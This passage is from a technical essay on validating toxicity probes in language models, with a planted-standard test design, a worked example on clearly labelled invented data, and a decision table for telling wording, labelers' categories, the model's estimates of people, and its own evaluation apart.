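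1. Train two copies of a model to predict how many members of each group would object to a comment. Both copies see the same examples, so both learn J for both groups.
2. Train the first copy to decide which comments to polish by A's standard, and the second by B's. The prompts for these decisions never name a group, so no word acts as a switch.
3. On each copy, train a probe using only comments on which the groups agree.
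4. Score both probes against A's labels on new comments where the groups disagree, with equal numbers of each kind.

The experimenter knows M in each copy, because training installed it. The table gives the AUROC to expect in the ideal case.

| What the probe reads | Copy that acts on A's standard | Copy that acts on B's standard |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own standard (M) | near 1 | near 0 |
| The estimate of A's judgment (J for A) | near 1 | near 1 |
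| The estimate of B's judgment (J for B) | near 0 | near 0 |
| Swear words | near 1 | near 1 |

Only a probe for M should reverse between the copies. The scores can't distinguish J for A from a detector of swear words, so the experimenter would also need to run a text baseline and check whether steering changes the model's predictions about A. If the full set of tests gives the wrong result on these models, there is little reason to trust its result on an ordinary model.

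Because the experimenter can choose the comments, collecting the 194 disagreements needed to detect a q of 0.6 wouldn't require searching through thousands of comments. A third copy, trained on votes shuffled between comments, would show what results the tests give when there is no standard to find. The experimenter also needs to record how the original model treats the same comments, because its earlier evaluation may remain after the new one is planted, and the probe may find the earlier one instead. If the tests succeed with clear rules, the experimenter could replace the rules with real votes from overlapping groups and see how similar the groups can become before the tests fail.

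No published study appears to have run such a test. The closest is probably *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), which studied whether models can tell if a person or an AI wrote a German text. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to otherwise identical training data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but became worse than chance on chat messages, where they followed the output of a probe trained on news texts in the original model. The new labels seem to have tied the model's answers to an existing direction that pointed the wrong way for chats. Training a model on group A's votes could similarly teach it something other than A's standard, so an experimenter should check the model's decisions on kinds of comment that weren't in its training data before testing any probe.

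Laubrock's probes on the text itself changed little, even though the answers changed. A planted standard may therefore show up only after the model has read the question about a comment, so the two-group test should take activations both at the end of the comment and where the model answers.

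## A worked example: a toxicity probe from labels to verdict

This example applies the whole procedure to a toxicity probe on an ordinary model, where no experimenter has planted the answer. The design comes from a real study, but **all the results for the 2,000 comments below are invented**. No published study seems to combine all of these tests, and one of the open challenges Xu and Jurgens list for the field is developing interpretability methods that account for annotator disagreement.

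### The study behind the design

In *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2025) had at least 50 women and 50 men rate each of 120 social media comments on a five-step scale from "very healthy" to "very toxic". Half of the comments could hurt women and half could hurt men, with equal numbers from the bottom, middle and top thirds of a classifier's toxicity scores. A group's toxicity rate is the share of its members who chose one of the two toxic levels.

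Amin and colleagues added about 15 non-binary raters per comment, then compared people's and language models' estimates of each group's rate. A single model estimate had a lower error than a single person's estimate for all three groups.

Models were much worse at predicting how groups differ. For each comment, Amin and colleagues subtracted the men's toxicity rate from the women's and correlated the result with the difference between a model's estimates for the two groups. The correlation was only 0.34 for the best model, and 0.27 for people estimating their own group's view. An estimator can therefore be fairly accurate for every group just because the groups agree about most comments, and a probe can have a high overall score for the same reason.

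### Three sets of labels

Suppose a researcher collects 2,000 comments of the same kind and labels each one in three ways:

- **Crowd:** 50 people of any gender rate the comment. It counts as toxic if at least half of them call it toxic or very toxic.
- **Targeted group:** 50 women rate each comment about women, and 50 men rate each comment about men, under the same rule.
- **Model's choices:** the probed model helps to compile a digest and decides 20 times, under varied wordings, whether to pass the comment on. It counts as toxic if the model withholds it at least half the time.

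Duan and colleagues paid $1.20 for 24 ratings, or 5 cents each. At that rate, each set of human labels would cost about $5,000 before fees, but the labels would be stable. If 40% of the rater pool would call a comment toxic, a panel of 50 raters would label it toxic only about 10% of the time, compared with 52% for four raters under the Civil Comments rule.

| Label sources (invented data) | Agreement | Disagreement set |
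|---|---|---|
| Crowd and targeted group | 90% | 200 comments |
| Crowd and model's choices | 88% | 240 comments |
| Targeted group and model's choices | 84% | 320 comments |

All three sources agree on 1,620 comments. They disagree on the rest, including "Typical man, couldn't find the milk with a map". Only 38% of the crowd call that comment toxic, but 54% of the men do, and the model withholds it 17 times out of 20.

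Real groups can differ more than this. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) found that members of a targeted group and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. But each side had only three raters, so random variation could explain more of the disagreement than it does here, and the outsiders included no members of the group, whereas the crowd in this example does.

The crowd labels 900 of the 2,000 comments toxic, and 880 are toxic according to the model's choices, so the disagreements aren't just due to one source being stricter. In practice a researcher may have to adjust the cut-off to get such similar totals. Yue found that Claude Haiku called 22% of news comments toxic and the crowd only 7.6%, so most of their disagreements were comments that only the model flagged.

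### Three probes with similar scores

The researcher takes activations from the end of each comment, before any question about it, and trains one linear probe on each set of labels. She uses cross-validation, so no probe scores a comment it was trained on. She then compares each probe's scores with the labels from every source.

| Probe trained on (invented data) | Accuracy against crowd | Accuracy against targeted group | Accuracy against model's choices |
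|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 91% | 87% | 85% |
| Targeted group | 88% | 89% | 85% |
| Model's choices | 85% | 83% | 91% |

All nine figures are between 83% and 91%, but the disagreement sets give a clearer picture.

| Probe trained on (invented data) | Crowd and group differ (200) | Crowd and model's choices differ (240) | Group and model's choices differ (320) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | matches crowd on 70% | matches crowd on 75% | matches group on 56% |
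| Targeted group | matches group on 55% | matches crowd on 63% | matches group on 63% |
| Model's choices | matches crowd on 60% | matches model on 75% | matches model on 75% |

Each probe also gives the shared label to about 95% of the 1,620 comments on which all three sources agree, so no probe has learned any source's labels in reverse.

### Three further tests

To investigate what produces these differences, the researcher trains a baseline text classifier on each set of labels, using a separate text-encoding model. The baseline trained on the crowd's labels matches the crowd's labels 86% of the time and the model's choices 84% of the time.

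Next, she keeps the comments the same but adds a prompt telling the model to treat jokes about men and women as friendly banter. She first checks that the prompt works on 200 mocking comments like the one about the milk, and the share the model withholds falls from 70% to 25%. A prompt of the same length about a keen gardener changes neither the model's choices nor any probe's scores. Gilg and colleagues ran a similar control to check that the reversal under their evil persona didn't come from merely having a persona prompt.

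Finally, she steers the model along each probe's direction while it reads a comment. She measures the model's estimate of how many people would call the comment toxic, and whether the model rejects the comment when choosing one of two as filler for a file that nobody will read. She uses comments that the model rejects about half the time, since Gilg and colleagues found that steering a harmless task upwards had little effect when the alternative was also harmless, probably because the model already rated most such tasks highly.

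She also turns off extended reasoning for the question about other people. In Amin and colleagues' study, models that reasoned at length often applied their own definition of toxicity instead of estimating the group's view. One predicted that 42% of non-binary people would object to a comment containing "MEN ARE TRASH", on the grounds that the comment wasn't aimed at them. The actual figure was 89%. An answer like that would mix J with M in the measurement meant to separate them.

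| Test (invented data) | Crowd probe | Group probe | Model-choice probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's match with its own label source on disagreements | 75% | 55% | 75% |
| Text baseline's match on the same comments | 58% | 54% | 54% |
| Change in score for mocking comments under the banter prompt, in standard deviations | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.3 |
| Steering: change in predicted share of people who object | +22 points | +9 points | +3 points |
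| Steering: change in how often the model rejects the comment as filler | +2 points | +4 points | +31 points |

The first two rows use the 240 comments on which the crowd's labels differ from the model's choices. For the group probe, they instead use the 200 comments on which the group and the crowd differ. Steering along random directions moves each output by at most 2 points.

### Reading the results

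The crowd probe's 91% accuracy shows that the activations carry information about the crowd's labels. Its 75% match on the disagreements (95% confidence interval 69% to 80%) is evidence against the claim that it reads M. It could still be reading wording, H or J.

The baseline's 58% makes wording an unlikely explanation for the whole result. The banter prompt is further evidence against M, because it changed the model's choices a great deal but hardly changed the probe's scores. Steering helps distinguish the two remaining candidates. Steering along the probe's direction changed the model's predictions about people a lot but left its choices alone, and there is no obvious reason for this if the probe had merely assembled the crowd's category from unrelated features. The evidence best supports the verdict that the crowd probe reads J, the model's estimate of what people in general would say.

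Errors in the model's choices could undermine this verdict by creating false disagreements. A probe that reads only M would look like this one only if the choices misstated the model's evaluation on about 10% of comments. The researcher therefore derives a second set of labels from the filler choices without steering. The two sets agree on 96% of comments, which implies an error rate of about 2% in each if the errors are independent. They could still share errors, for instance if the model avoids anything to do with gender, so she reads a sample of the withheld comments to look for such a pattern.

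The group probe is 89% accurate against the group's labels, but its 55% match on the disagreements has an interval of 48% to 62%, which includes guessing. The steering effects are also too small and mixed to show whether the probe found the group's concept. The model may not represent how the targeted group's view differs from the crowd's, which would fit the weak correlations in Amin and colleagues' study. It may also represent the difference too faintly for this test to detect. To distinguish a true rate of 55% from guessing, the researcher would need about 780 disagreements, which would require labeling about 7,800 comments.

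The model-choice probe has the best claim to M. It beats its text baseline on the disagreements, and its scores change with the model's preferences. Steering along its direction changes a choice in which nobody's reaction matters, but barely changes the model's predictions about people. The claim covers only the default assistant. The banter prompt is also an instruction, so the scores may have changed because the model was complying with it. Steering changed the filler choice without that prompt, which makes this explanation less likely.

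These verdicts matter to a safety researcher who wants to know whether the model registers abuse. Crowdworkers labelled as toxic 130 comments that the model usually lets through. The crowd probe flags 96 of them, which would suggest that the model registered the abuse and let it through anyway. The model-choice probe flags only 32, which suggests that the model did not register most of them as abusive. A researcher who relied on the crowd probe would investigate why the model doesn't act on its judgment, rather than why that judgment is wrong.

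### Decision table

The table covers the patterns a researcher is most likely to see when comparing the crowd's labels with the model's choices. The prompt counts as a test only if it changes the model's choices.

| On disagreements, the probe matches | Text baseline on the same comments | Score under the preference prompt | Steering changes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the crowd | does as well | stays the same | neither output | Surface wording |
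| the crowd | does clearly worse | stays the same | neither output | The labelers' category (H), with no sign that the model uses it |
| the crowd | does clearly worse | stays the same | predictions about people | The model's estimate of people's judgment (J) |
| the model's choices | does clearly worse | follows the new choices | choices where nobody's reaction matters | The model's own evaluation (M), for the persona tested |
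| the crowd | does as well | stays the same | predictions about people | Undecided between J and wording that affects the model's predictions |
| the model's choices | does as well | stays the same | either output | Undecided between M and wording that affects the model's choices |
| the model's choices | does clearly worse | follows the new choices | both outputs | Undecided: J may influence the choice, or one variable may serve as both J and M |
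| each about half the time | any result | any result | any result | Undecided: the probe may read a mixture, or the test may be too small |

Wording can affect the model's choices as well as the crowd's labels. Yue found that Claude Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that didn't contain "you" and 51% of those that contained it four or more times. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. On comments that Haiku and the crowd label differently, a probe that only counted "you" could therefore match Haiku quite well and look like a probe for M. Rewriting the comments in the third person would show that the probe was only counting "you". When Yue rewrote clearly non-toxic replies deep in a thread this way, the share that Haiku flagged fell from 28.4% to 19.5%.

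### One changed number

Suppose the text baseline trained on the crowd's labels were 80% accurate against the model's choices instead of 84%, and every other overall score stayed the same. The verdict on the crowd probe would then change.

A paper could report the same headline in both cases: the probe beats the text baseline by 91% to 86%. But a reader who knows how often the two label sources disagree can work out how the baseline did on those disagreements. The method is to divide the gap between its two accuracies by the disagreement rate, add 1 and halve the result:

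- With 84%, the gap is 2 points. Since 2 ÷ 12 is 0.17, the baseline matches the crowd on 58% of the disagreements.
- With 80%, the gap is 6 points. Since 6 ÷ 12 is 0.5, the baseline matches the crowd on 75% of the disagreements, exactly as often as the probe.

In the second case, wording alone predicts the crowd's side of the disagreements as well as the activations do. The probe still labels 100 more comments correctly than the baseline, but all three sources agree on 80 of those, and only the targeted group differs on the other 20. None of the advantage comes from comments that could distinguish the crowd's category from the model's evaluation. Steering still changes the model's predictions about people, but a direction for insulting words could do that too. The verdict therefore changes from J to undecided.

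The calculation needs the baseline's accuracy against each source and the rate at which the sources disagree. Many papers score their probes against only one source, but readers can sometimes still work out a minimum for how often the probes match that source when the two disagree. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports that the verdicts of 50 models acting as judges matched human labels 45.6% of the time, while probes on the models' activations matched them 84.6% of the time. Even if the probes matched the human labels wherever the verdicts did, they must also have matched them on at least 72% of the remaining items (0.390 ÷ 0.544), assuming that both figures cover the same items. The paper treats this as a human preference signal that the judges' output fails to express, but the probes may simply have learned the labelers' category, as in the earlier study of search results.

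A reader should also check whether the paper reports the text baseline on more than one test set. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests, using prompts in which alarming words appeared in both harmful and harmless examples. On held-out prompts of this kind, the probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. On prompts from other sources, the AUROCs were 0.669 to 0.840 for the probes and 0.640 for the text classifier, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The first test alone would have made the probes seem much less dependent on wording than they were.
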